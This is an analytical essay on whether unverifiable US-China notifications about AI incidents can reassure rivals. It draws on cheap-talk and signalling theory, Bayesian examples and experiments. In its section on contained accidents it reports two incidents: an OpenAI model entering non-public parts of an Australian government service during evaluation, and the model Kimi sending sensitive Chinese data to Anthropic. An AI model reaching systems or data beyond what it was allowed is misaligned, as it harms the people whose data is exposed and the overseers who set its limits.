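# How far AI notifications reassure when no rival can check them

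## What is notified, and what makes a notification reassuring

A confidence-building measure is an exchange of information or a practice that aims to reduce mistrust between states, usually without limiting what they may build. Most of the familiar ones date from the Cold War. In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to tell each other immediately about any accident or unauthorised act that might set off a nuclear weapon. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act in 1975 agreed to announce military manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops in Europe at least three weeks ahead, so that a government that saw a neighbour's tanks gathering would know it was an exercise. In 1988 the two superpowers agreed to announce launches of their long-range ballistic missiles at least a day in advance. These agreements made each side less likely to misjudge what the other was doing, though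 they didn't remove any weapons.

A notification is a statement from one government or developer to a rival that an event has happened, will happen or has not happened. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for notifications about artificial intelligence. Many of the AI events that a rival would most like to hear about take place inside a computer or a laboratory, so the rival receiving a notification often cannot check for itself whether it is true, at least not before it has to respond. Whether such an uncheckable notification gives the receiver reason to relax depends on why the sender made it and whether a sender with worse intentions would have made it too.

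### Events that leave little or no outside trace

An algorithmic advance lets developers get more ability out of the same chips by changing how they train or run a model. It consists of code and the knowledge of a few researchers. The data centre draws the same power as before, the company orders no new hardware, and the small experiments that led to the advance look like the laboratory's other experiments. A rival may notice much later that the laboratory's models have improved, but better data or more chips could explain the improvement just as well.

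Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, to give it a new skill or change how it behaves. The original training of a leading model can occupy a large data centre for months, so an outsider with satellite images and records of chip sales has some chance of noticing it. A fine-tuning run may need only a small share of those chips for a few days, in a data centre that would be busy anyway. The building's heat and electricity use don't show whether the model is learning to draft contracts or to hack into power stations.

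Developers can also use a new model internally well before they sell it, or without ever selling it. The model runs on existing machines, and its output goes to staff over the company's own network. A rival can buy access to products on the market and test them, but it cannot test a model that is not for sale, or count how many copies are at work and on what. This matters a good deal if the model is helping with AI research, because its owner's lead can then grow without any release that would alert the rival.

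A contained accident is one that staff stop before it affects anything outside the laboratory, such as a model under test ignoring its instructions or reaching files it was not supposed to access. The evidence is a set of logs that the laboratory owns. Two incidents that were not contained show how containment affects what outsiders can check. EconoTimes (2026), in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November...*, recounted OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal training and evaluation exercise in June 2026. The Australian service was therefore a second place to look for traces. In the other incident, according to *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026), US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Kimi, a Chinese model, had sent sensitive Chinese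 data to the American developer Anthropic. There the evidence reached a company on the rival's side. Outsiders would have had nothing to find if either model had stayed on its developer's own machines.

The last case is a decision to pause training, which is hard for outsiders to see. A developer that stops training a model still serves its customers, its staff still come to work, and the freed chips can be put to other uses the same day. Even an observer who managed to see one data centre shut down would not know whether the training had moved to another. A pause is also easy to reverse, and secretly resuming training would be as hard to detect as the pause itself.

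A missile, by contrast, gives off a plume that infrared satellites detect within minutes of launch, and it follows a path that radar can track. A launch notification therefore mostly explains something the receiver will soon see for itself.

A rival may well learn the truth about these AI events eventually, because employees talk and change jobs, spies recruit them, and intelligence services break into networks. But a government can't easily plan around such discoveries, and it can't wait for them if it has to decide this week whether to speed up its own programme.

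### "This happened", "nothing else happened" and "we will not do this"

Notifications about such events make three different kinds of claim, and they are not equally hard to believe.

"This happened" is a claim about one event, so the sender can support it with specific evidence. It can share part of a log, describe the fault precisely enough for the receiver's engineers to reproduce it on their own models, or demonstrate the new ability. The receiver may still be unable to check the claim in time, and the sender may have reasons to invent an event, such as to exaggerate its progress or mislead the rival's researchers. Still, one good piece of evidence would mostly settle whether the event happened.

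"We will not do this" is a promise. When the sender makes it, the receiver has no fact to check, because the sender has not yet acted and may not have decided how it will act. The receiver has to judge the sender's future interests. It helps a little that a promise names a particular act, because the receiver knows what to watch for and the sender can sometimes arrange to suffer a loss if it breaks its word.

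The claim that "nothing else happened" is the hardest of the three to believe, partly because it covers every laboratory, every run and every day in the period, so no single piece of evidence can establish it. A sender that opens the logs of ten projects has shown nothing about an eleventh. To prove the claim, a government would have to open everything, which would give away the secrets it built the programme to obtain. Even then, the receiver would have to trust that nothing had been withheld.

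It is also easier to falsely report that there were no other events than to falsely report an event, because the sender only has to leave something out instead of making up a story and keeping it consistent. If the omission is discovered, the sender can plead ignorance.

A further difficulty is that the plea may be true, since an honest sender may not know the answer. Suppose a country has 30 laboratories that could carry out a worrying fine-tuning run, and its government is 98 per cent sure of each one, independently of the others, that it has not done so. The chance that none of the 30 has done so is 0.98 to the power of 30, or about 0.55. These figures are only illustrative, but they are not obviously pessimistic. Brown reported that Bessent told Axios in October that his government's reviews of new models were voluntary, so Washington's knowledge of the American laboratories depends at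 least partly on what they offer to show. Beijing has a different problem, because many Chinese developers publish their models for others to use and adapt. Once a model is on thousands of private computers, no ministry can vouch for what people have trained it to do.

A notification that makes one of the other claims often also implies that "nothing else happened". A government that reports an accident and says its engineers have contained it is also claiming that nothing further came of it. A receiver told of one fine-tuning run may assume that there were no others. An exploitative sender could give a true and well-documented account of something minor so that the receiver believes there is nothing else to report. The receiver could verify the whole notification and still be wrong about whether something more serious had happened.

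### The US–China incident channel

The most prominent attempt to arrange AI notifications between rivals is a recent US proposal to China. On 20 September 2026, after talks in New York with the Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng, Bessent described it to reporters as a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. He spoke of moving "from opaque to more transparency" between the two leading AI powers. *Bessent* (ABC News, 2026) reports both his remarks and the account from Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which mentioned issues "relating to AI" without specifics. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, the United States had kept its chip export controls out of the proposal, and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

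Both governments accepted this in principle within the week. President Xi Jinping was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and both governments then published lists of what he and President Trump had agreed. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) gives the Chinese list. Under its seventh item, the two sides agreed to establish a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", with the next exchange in November, and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents". The White House fact sheet, quoted in *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (The Korea Times, 2026), used nearly the same words but called the technology "super intelligence", or SI, the name Trump prefers. The two sides had just held their first exchange, as *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) notes, so both could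 call the November one the "next".

Each government devoted one sentence to the channel. Separately, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that, according to analysts, the summit had produced no breakthrough but had created working groups that could keep disputes from escalating.

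It soon became clear that the agreed alert system still had to be built. A week after the summit, Bessent told Axios that he planned to propose a notification process and thought Beijing would accept it. Brown reported that the talks had covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups that might use AI for cyber or biological attacks. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that Washington and Beijing had settled on a direct line over which each could warn the other of a serious incident. He expected them to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. He also said that they "should harbor no illusions" about their differences. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump agreed to the alert system in September but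 was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Scott (2026) wrote in *AI Chip Dispute And Expiring Trade Truce Cloud Trump's Shenzhen Summit* that a dispute over advanced AI chips was threatening to overshadow the meeting. Catherine Thorbecke (December 2026) reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said afterwards the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said the two countries would keep AI "always under human control". Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* that no written statement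 released after the talks contained this agreement. It is an especially weak form of "we will not do this", since one side announced it aloud and neither wrote it down. The leaders are next expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

Most of what would make the channel usable is still undefined. Just after the September summit, Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. Nearly two months later, on the eve of Shenzhen, EconoTimes found that neither government had publicly answered these questions, said who would staff the channel, or explained what either side should do after an alert.

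The missing threshold matters most for reassurance, because without one a month with no notifications has no definite meaning. If the two governments had agreed to report, say, every case in which a model copied itself to a machine outside its developer's control, a month without notifications would amount to a claim that no such case had occurred, which the receiver could believe or not. As it is, a government that hid an accident can always say later that it had not thought the accident serious enough to report.

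Staffing affects what an alert can contain and how quickly it can arrive. Laboratory engineers will usually know about an accident first. Their account has to pass through a company's lawyers and a government department before it reaches the other government, and it may be delayed and lose detail. The receiving office then needs people who can tell a routine fault from an alarming one.

In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche looked back to the crisis contacts between Washington and Moscow. He argued that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when to notify each other and no shared understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Existing hotlines between the two countries are not an encouraging precedent, since Chinese officials have left some American calls unanswered. Kyle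 Chan of the Brookings Institution suggested starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, but warned that distrust could hinder even these.

### How a message changes a belief

Even if the governments filled all these gaps, a government that received an alert would still have to judge whether the event took place and what sort of government sent the alert. The second question matters more for whether it can relax. Theorists' models of this problem usually include only two types of sender. A restrained sender would not use an AI lead against its rival, while an exploiting sender would. Only the sender knows which type it is. Real governments fall somewhere in between, change their minds and contain factions that disagree, but two types are enough to show how a message can inform the receiver.

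An accurate notification can fail to reassure. An exploiting sender may report a real accident because it wants help with the repair, or because it expects the news to leak anyway. The receiver then learns about the accident but little about the sender. To be reassured, the receiver needs messages that a restrained sender is more likely to send than an exploiting sender is.

Messages can differ in this respect because of what the sender gives up to send them. Cheap talk is a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds nobody and cannot be verified. An alert that a laboratory has contained an accident is close to cheap talk under the terms published so far, since neither government has announced any check on alerts or any penalty for false ones. A costly signal is an act or statement that informs because an exploiting sender would lose too much, in money or otherwise, by imitating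 it. For example, a government that let foreign inspectors into its largest data centre would give up secrecy, which is worth more to a sender that plans to exploit its lead than to one that does not.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the size of the effect. In this example, two governments have agreed to notify each other of a certain kind of event. The receiver thinks its rival is equally likely to be restrained or exploiting, so its prior, the probability it assigns to restraint before any message, is 0.5. It judges that a restrained sender would notify with probability 0.9, since muddle, caution or failure to notice the event would sometimes prevent a notification, and that an exploiting sender would notify with probability 0.6.

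It may help to picture 1,000 such rivals, 500 of each kind. Of the restrained ones 450 notify, and of the exploiting ones 300 do. A notification therefore comes from a restrained sender in 450 cases out of 750. Written as a formula:

P(restrained, given a notification) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6

The other 250 rivals stay silent, and 50 of them are restrained. Silence thus lowers the receiver's belief to 50/250, or 0.2.

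A message's strength is its likelihood ratio, the probability that a restrained sender would send it divided by the probability that an exploiting sender would. The ratio is 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, for a notification and 0.1/0.4, or 0.25, for silence. Multiplying the prior odds that the sender is restrained by this ratio gives the new odds. Even odds become 1.5 to 1 after a notification, a probability of 0.6, and 1 to 4 after silence, a probability of 0.2.

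If the exploiting sender notifies with probability 0.9, as the restrained one does, the ratio is 1 whichever message arrives, and the receiver's belief stays at 0.5.

| Exploiting sender notifies with probability | Message received | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the sender is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | Notification | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | Silence | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | Notification | 1 | 0.5 |
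| 0.9 | Silence | 1 | 0.5 |

The restrained sender is equally frank in both halves of the table, but in the lower half its frankness does not reassure the receiver. The halves differ in how the receiver expects the exploiting sender to behave. A government therefore cannot make its notifications reassuring through candour alone, because their value depends on what the receiver thinks a worse government would have said in its place.

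In the upper half, notifications arrive three times in four and raise the receiver's belief that a sender is restrained from 0.5 to 0.6. Silence comes one time in four and lowers that belief to 0.2, so the two effects cancel on average. They would cancel for any message and any numbers, as long as the receiver's estimates are right. Therefore, if notifications reassure the receiver, silence must alarm it, and it becomes more suspicious of the 50 restrained senders that kept quiet through muddle or ignorance. Notifications help the receiver sort its rivals better, but that is useful only if it would act differently at 0.6 or at 0.2 than at 0.5, which depends on its decision threshold.

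For AI events, silence is weaker evidence than the table suggests, because the calculation assumes the receiver knows there was something to report. It would know this after a missile test, because it would have seen the launch. With a fine-tuning run or a contained accident, it cannot tell whether the sender hid an event or had none to report, so most silences would change its belief much less. Regular declarations on fixed dates would restore some of the evidence that silence provides, because the receiver can see when one is missing. But a regular declaration that there is nothing to report is itself a claim that "nothing else happened".

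The favourable case depends on the figure of 0.6 for the exploiting sender. If a sender loses nothing by notifying and the message makes its rival relax, an exploiting sender has good reason to notify as often as a restrained one. The ratio then falls to 1 and the receiver does best to ignore the messages, an outcome game theorists call a babbling equilibrium.

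## The sceptical view: a notification that any government would send tells its rival nothing

Sceptics expect AI notifications to end in a babbling equilibrium, in which receivers ignore them because a government that planned to exploit an AI lead would send the same notifications as one that didn't. They also argue that notifications do harm, because they can falsely reassure a government that ought to stay alert, give away technical hints, or bury an important notice under trivial ones. The two claims are in slight tension, since notifications that everyone ignored could not give false reassurance. A sceptic who holds both must think that some governments will listen when they shouldn't.

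### How messages lose their meaning

The example of 1,000 rivals shows how notifications could stop being informative. A notification raised the receiver's belief in restraint from 0.5 to 0.6, and silence lowered it to 0.2. Suppose the receiver postpones an expansion of its own AI programme at 0.6 and speeds the programme up at 0.2. An exploiting sender much prefers the postponement and loses nothing by notifying, so the 200 exploiting senders that had stayed silent start to notify as well.

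Now 450 restrained senders and 500 exploiting ones notify, so the receiver's belief that a notifying sender is restrained falls to 450/950, or about 0.47. The only silent senders are the 50 restrained ones that failed to notify because of muddle or caution, so silence proves restraint. Some exploiting senders would notice this and go quiet. The switching stops when exploiting senders notify nine times in ten, as restrained senders do. The receiver's belief is then 0.5 after either a notification or silence, so the receiver treats the two alike and no sender can gain by changing its message.

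The result doesn't depend on these numbers. If two free messages drew different responses, and both types of sender preferred the same response, both would send the message that drew it.

The sceptical argument depends on the claim that any government would send the same notification. *Cheap Talk*, by Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin (1996), shows why this matters with the example of a job applicant called Sally. A firm has a demanding job and an easy one, and only Sally knows whether her ability is high. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her, she can simply tell the firm, which has every reason to believe her. Even here there is a babbling equilibrium, in which the firm ignores Sally and she loses nothing by talking nonsense, but Farrell and Rabin call it absurd for people who share a language. If the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability, she will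 claim high ability either way, and the firm learns nothing from the claim. To show that AI notifications are empty, sceptics must show that governments are like Sally in this second case.

James Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave the best-known reason for thinking that such notifications tell a rival nothing. War destroys lives and property, so some settlement would usually leave both sides better off than fighting. Governments may miss it because each has private information about its own strength and will to fight, and an incentive to misrepresent both to get a better deal. In Fearon's model, state B announces what it would fight for, state A decides how much of a disputed territory to seize, and B then gives way or fights. If A seized less after some announcements than after others, B would always make the one that led to the smallest seizure, whether or not it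 was willing to fight. A therefore seizes the same amount whatever B says, leaving aside cases in which A chooses the amount at random, and the risk of war is as high as if B could not speak.

Fearon gives the example of 21 July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that his government would not stand for military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but German leaders gave it little weight because they knew that Russia would want to sound determined whether or not it was. On 18 July, the German foreign secretary had already written that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg".

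In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win a war with Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff thought his country had about a 50 percent chance if it attacked immediately. Japan could not correct the Russians by talking, because they had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia stop it. A laboratory with a secret algorithmic advance is in a similar position, because the best proof of the advance is the code, and showing the code would give the advance away.

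Unlike in these cases, the sender of a reassuring notification wants to look less dangerous than it may be. But Fearon notes that states also have reasons to understate their strength, such as protecting a surprise attack or avoiding looking like the aggressor. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies his reasoning to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It says misrepresentation is one source of a significant risk of pre-emptive war, but gives more weight to the difficulty of making agreements that will hold.

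The sceptics' practical advice goes back to the political scientist Robert Jervis. According to the profile *Robert Jervis: Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics*, Jervis distinguished in 1970 between signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", and indices, which are too costly or too much a part of the actor's make-up to fake. A message that a laboratory has paused training is a signal, while a new power station beside a data centre is an index of how much computing its owner expects to do. A careful government would watch the indices. But fine-tuning runs and contained accidents offer few of them, so a government that ignores the signals may have almost nothing left to go on.

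### Aumann's game

Robert Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, argued that words alone can fail to help two governments even when both prefer mutual restraint. His example is a game in which each side cooperates or defects. For AI, cooperating could mean holding back from a dangerous race, and defecting could mean racing. Each cell lists government 1's payoff first, then government 2's.

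| | Government 2 cooperates | Government 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Government 1 cooperates | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Government 1 defects | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each government does best by matching the other. If the other cooperates, it gets 9 by cooperating and 8 by defecting. If the other defects, it gets 0 by cooperating and 7 by defecting. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are therefore both Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. Mutual cooperation is better for both, but a government that cooperates alone gets nothing.

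Let p be the probability that the other side cooperates. Cooperating then yields 9p on average, and defecting yields 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Cooperating is better only if 9p > 7 + p, so p must be above 7/8, or 87.5 per cent.

Suppose government 1 can announce its plan before both sides choose. It gets more when its rival cooperates, whether it cooperates itself (9 rather than 0) or defects (8 rather than 7), so it announces cooperation whatever it plans to do. Government 2 learns only that its rival would like it to cooperate, which it already knew from the payoffs. If it thought government 1 had a 0.5 probability of cooperating before the announcement, it still thinks so afterwards, and it defects.

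The announcement would need a likelihood ratio of 7 to move government 2 from even odds to the 7 to 1 that it needs. The notification in the earlier example had a ratio of 1.5. Neither government in Aumann's game is greedy or hostile. A government may defect only because it fears that its rival will, but it would still be one point better off if the rival trusted it.

### Why silence does not give a sender away

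A receiver that can't trust a rival's statements might still learn from what the rival declines to say. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed how this works for sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. Buyers assume that a seller with good products would prove their quality, so they take silence as a sign of poor quality.

The same logic applies to a government that wants its rival to think its secret AI lead is small. The lead could be 0, 3, 6, 9 or 12 months, each equally likely. If governments kept silent whatever their lead, the rival would assume the average, 6 months, so a government with a lead of 0 or 3 months would do better to prove its lead. The average among those still silent would then be 9 months, so a government with a lead of 6 months would also prefer to prove it, and after that so would one with a lead of 9. Only a government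 with a lead of 12 months would stay silent, and the rival could infer its lead from that silence.

Every step of this argument requires governments to prove their claims. Without proof, a government with a 12-month lead can claim to have no lead as easily as a government that has none. All five kinds of government then make that claim, and the rival's estimate of the lead returns to 6 months.

AI demonstrations tend to prove only a minimum level of ability. A government can demonstrate a model to show that it has a certain ability, but no demonstration can show that it has nothing better in reserve. It can prove that its lead is at least 6 months, but not that it is at most 6. The disclosure argument might therefore work for a government that wants to look strong, but it fails for one that wants to look harmless, which is the case that matters for reassurance.

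Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, contrasted AI with nuclear weapons in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026). Missiles and warheads have signatures that a rival can detect and count, he wrote, but algorithms are much harder to count, and it is harder still to work out everything that a given algorithm can do. In *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration*, Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2024) want governments to share the results of tests on their models, because governments could otherwise bluff about their abilities, exaggerate them or play them down. But they acknowledge that such tests give only a partial view of what a model can do. A government can also leave its most worrying model out of the tests.

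A government may also stay silent on principle, whatever its laboratories have done. Farrell and Rabin give an example in which Sally knows which of two jobs needs doing. She gets a payoff of 2 if she reveals which one and the firm hires her for it, and 3 if the firm hires her as a manager who can choose the job later. In theory, she reveals the answer in one equilibrium, but only if the firm interprets even "I won't tell you" as naming one of the jobs. A firm that understands the refusal does best to hire her as a manager, so she refuses. Governments can make a similarly well-understood refusal by citing "national security".

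### What a possible decisive lead adds

In Aumann's game, a defector gains only one point by deceiving its rival. The gain could be far larger if AI offered a decisive lead, an advantage large and lasting enough to let one side dominate its rivals. Suppose that racing against a trusting rival gives a government a 10 per cent chance of a decisive lead, which it values at 60, and otherwise the usual payoff of 8. Its average payoff is then 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 8, or 13.2, which is more than the 9 it would get if both sides cooperated. The game has become a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. A government that promised not to race would now want to break its promise even if it was sure that its rival would keep its own.

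*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, the other side might attack data centres to stop the project. Misleading the rival about the project's progress would be one of the few ways to race without provoking an attack, so a racing government has a strong reason to send false notifications. Katzke and Futerman doubt that the deception could succeed, because rivals can monitor energy use, construction, supply chains and researchers, but they concede that monitoring would become harder if better algorithms greatly reduced the scale of training. They regard a public statement as a relatively weak commitment, and they think no realistic commitment between states could change the incentives when survival is at stake.

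Sceptics still think governments could avoid a race. Because a race could end in war or in an AI system that nobody controls, they expect each side to hold back if it is confident enough that the other will. Suppose these dangers cut Aumann's payoff for mutual defection from 7 to 1 and his payoff for defecting alone from 8 to 2. Cooperation is then the better choice whenever the receiver puts the chance that its rival will cooperate above 1/8, so a receiver that starts at even odds would cooperate without hearing anything. But a defector would still get 2 instead of 1 if its rival cooperated, so it too would announce cooperation, and the announcement would tell the receiver nothing.

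An obvious remedy is to let each side check the other's notifications. In *Proving the Negative*, Mark Daley (2026) considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare all training runs above a certain size in advance and let monitors confirm them. Daley thinks this is plausible if both sides expect to go on developing AI, neither expects a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and the cost of an emergency effort to catch up exceeds the benefit of secrecy. If a large lead would be decisive, a government that was behind would welcome the warning, but the leader, whose notifications matter most, would have no incentive to take part.

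Even governments that want warning may not agree on checks, because checks reveal more than compliance. To confirm that a training run stayed below a limit, monitors may need records of chips, networks and workloads. They could also use these records to learn how fast a country can mobilise its computers and which sites do secret work. Daley argues that the inspected government will therefore restrict access, leaving doubts about compliance, and that opponents of the agreement at home will use those doubts to demand more access. Better analysis wouldn't necessarily end this cycle, since software that is good at spotting a forbidden run is also good at extracting secrets from the records.

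Daley cites the nuclear test ban as a precedent. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. The treaty the two countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley would like monitoring systems that let the inspected side see exactly what information leaves its sites, but regards it as unproven that they could withstand a hostile state. The agreement Daley considers would cover only large training runs, which are far easier to monitor than fine-tuning.

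### How notifications can do harm

The most serious harm that sceptics describe is false comfort. In July 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, pretended to go along with British proposals for a conference to mediate between Austria and Serbia, while Germany secretly backed Austria's plans. Fearon suggests that the British foreign secretary may therefore not have seen the need for a stronger warning to Germany until 29 July, by which time it had become harder for either Austria or Germany to back down. The Soviet Union later filed declarations about its biological laboratories while running a secret weapons programme.

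Rational receivers in the models would not be reassured by a notification that any government would send, but real leaders might be. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo 2013) used more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports to study how British leaders judged Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations judged the Soviet Union. The evidence best fitted the view that leaders often rely on vivid personal impressions, even when the adversary gives up nothing to create them, and sometimes overlook actions that involve real sacrifice. Intelligence agencies paid more attention to weapons. A minister who telephones a counterpart and describes a laboratory accident in detail may thus have more effect than a table of chip imports. Yarhi-Milo expects leaders who already distrust an adversary to dismiss even reassurance that requires sacrifice, so false comfort is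 mainly a risk for leaders already inclined to trust.

A notification can also speed up the receiver's research. Suppose a laboratory has divided its researchers equally among five possible ways to make training cheaper. If a rival's notification reveals which one has worked, the laboratory can put five times as many people on it. Even a vaguer notice, that some method has halved the cost of training, would show that the search is worth continuing. The sender can leave out the technical details, but then the receiver has less to judge the claim by.

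Finally, too many notices can make the serious ones harder to identify. Suppose a government receives 200 notices, 2 of them serious, and its analysts flag 90 per cent of serious notices and 5 per cent of routine ones. On average they flag 1.8 serious notices and 9.9 routine ones, so only about 15 per cent of the flagged notices are serious. If the government had received only 20 notices, 2 of them serious, the same analysts would have flagged an average of 1.8 serious notices and 0.9 routine ones, and about 67 per cent of the flagged notices would have been serious.

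A sender could produce such a flood without lying, and the US–China channel has no published threshold that would rule it out. The damage depends on how fast the notices arrive. A competent office could easily handle a dozen flagged notices in a year, and a flagged notice is still about 15 times more likely to be serious than one picked at random. If a dozen arrived in one night during a crisis, officials might have time to investigate only two or three.

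### When people believe announcements anyway

Farrell and Rabin argue that cheap talk can be informative, and they propose two tests for a statement of intent. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true, and self-committing if the speaker, once believed, would want to carry it out. If Susan wants to dine with Roberto and tells him which restaurant she is going to, her message passes both tests. She has no reason to send him to the wrong place, and once she expects him at the right one, she wants to go there herself. A promise to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma fails both tests.

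In Aumann's game, the promise to cooperate is self-committing, since a government that expects its rival to cooperate does best to cooperate too. But it isn't self-signalling, since a government that planned to defect would also want its rival to believe the promise. Aumann thought the promise was therefore worthless. Farrell and Rabin saw the force of his argument but suspected that talk would still help a good deal. Fearon, whose work sceptics rely on, also thought it far-fetched that two states would fail to reach the better outcome in a game of this general kind if coordination were their only problem.

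Gary Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, tested this in an experiment with 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all undergraduates. They played ten rounds in anonymous pairs that changed each round. In the main version, one player in each pair marked an intended move on a slip of paper, the other read it, and then both chose. One set of payoffs was Aumann's multiplied by ten, in pesetas, so that mutual cooperation earned each player 90 pesetas, or about 60 US cents. Two other sets gave a lone cooperator 10 or 50 pesetas instead of nothing. Charness also ran the game without messages, the game with senders who chose their move before writing the message, and a prisoner's dilemma with messages.

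| Version of the experiment | Senders who announced cooperation | Rounds in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Message first, then move | 95% | 86% |
| No message | – | 16% |
| Sender's move first, then message | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 2% |

With Aumann's own payoffs, both players cooperated in 86 per cent of rounds with messages (77 of 90) and 17 per cent without. Across the three sets of payoffs, 94 per cent of the senders who announced cooperation then cooperated, and receivers believed them about as often. Hardly any senders lied, although lying would have benefited them in the way Aumann described.

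Messages had helped much less in an earlier experiment at the University of Manchester, reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997). The 160 subjects played games with and without messages, and when messages were allowed, both players announced their intentions at the same time. In a game with the structure of Aumann's, messages raised mutual cooperation only from 5.5 to 18.5 per cent of rounds. In a nearly identical game, in which a defector had no reason to care what the other player did, they raised it from 2 to 70 per cent. Players who announced cooperation kept their word 45 per cent of the time in the first game and 87 per cent in the second, as one would expect from Aumann's reasoning. When Charness tried the Manchester payoffs in Barcelona with written messages from one player only, 84 per cent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. The form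 of the messages and differences between the two groups of students seem to have mattered at least as much as the payoffs.

*Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010) describes how Germany, using only private and noncommittal statements, made Russia more inclined to expect that Germany would fight for Austria. Most theories of how states inform each other imply that this was impossible. One case cannot show how often such statements work, but it does show that a rival sometimes takes them into account.

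The order of moves in the Barcelona experiment matters for AI notifications. "We will not do this" is sent before the act, as in the version where 86 per cent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. "This happened" and "nothing else happened" are sent afterwards, when the sender already knows what it has done. In Charness's version of that situation, 38 per cent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation, but the six groups varied widely. Two cooperated almost throughout, and two soon gave up. On this evidence, a promise to pause training might reassure a rival more than a report that training has already stopped, even though the report is about a fact.

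The prisoner's dilemma result is the best experimental support for the sceptics' worry about a decisive lead. Its payoffs were the same as in one of the other sets except that a player who defected against a cooperator earned 120 pesetas instead of 80. In the 80-peseta version, 88 per cent of rounds ended in mutual cooperation. Most senders still promised to cooperate when the payoff rose to 120, but only about one in eight of those who promised did so. The students were playing for less than a dollar a round, so the percentages can't be carried over to governments, but they suggest that the sceptics' argument is much stronger when a successful lie would bring a decisive lead rather than a small advantage.

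## The shared-danger view: cheap words inform when neither side gains much from misleading the other

When two governments share a danger, the response each wants from the other depends partly on the truth, contrary to what the sceptical argument assumes. If a fault in one country's AI systems could spread to the other's, the government that finds it wants its rival to react strongly to a serious fault and mildly to a trivial one. It may want a slightly stronger reaction than its rival would choose, but exaggerating wildly would hurt it too. That government can therefore pass on part of what it knows through free, unverifiable messages, and economists have worked out how much.

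### Why rough categories work when exact figures fail

The standard model comes from Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a free message, and the receiver then makes a decision that affects them both. Crawford and Sobel proved that the sender in effect reports only which of several intervals the truth lies in.

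Suppose a government (the sender) discovers a fault that also affects the models of its rival (the receiver). The fault's severity is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. The receiver must decide what share of its models to take offline. If it knew the severity, it would choose a share equal to that value. The sender wants the share to be higher than the severity by an amount b, called the bias. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual share and its ideal share.

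Suppose b is 0.05. If the receiver believed exact figures, a sender with a fault of severity 0.40 would report 0.45. A receiver that expected this would subtract 0.05, the sender would then add 0.10, and the receiver would soon learn nothing from the figures.

Three rough categories do better. The sender calls a fault "minor" if its severity is below 0.133, "moderate" if it is between 0.133 and 0.467, and "severe" if it is higher. The receiver responds with the midpoint of the interval, which is 0.067, 0.30 or 0.733. A sender with a fault of 0.40 would like a response of 0.45. If it says "moderate", the response is 0.15 too low, but if it exaggerates and says "severe", the response is 0.28 too high, so it tells the truth.

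The boundaries have to fall where the sender is indifferent between two messages. At a severity of 0.133 it wants a response of 0.183, which is halfway between 0.067 and 0.30. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) shows that this condition makes each interval longer than the one below it by 4b. With N intervals, the shortest has a length of 1/N − 2b(N − 1), so N messages are possible only if

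2N(N − 1)b < 1

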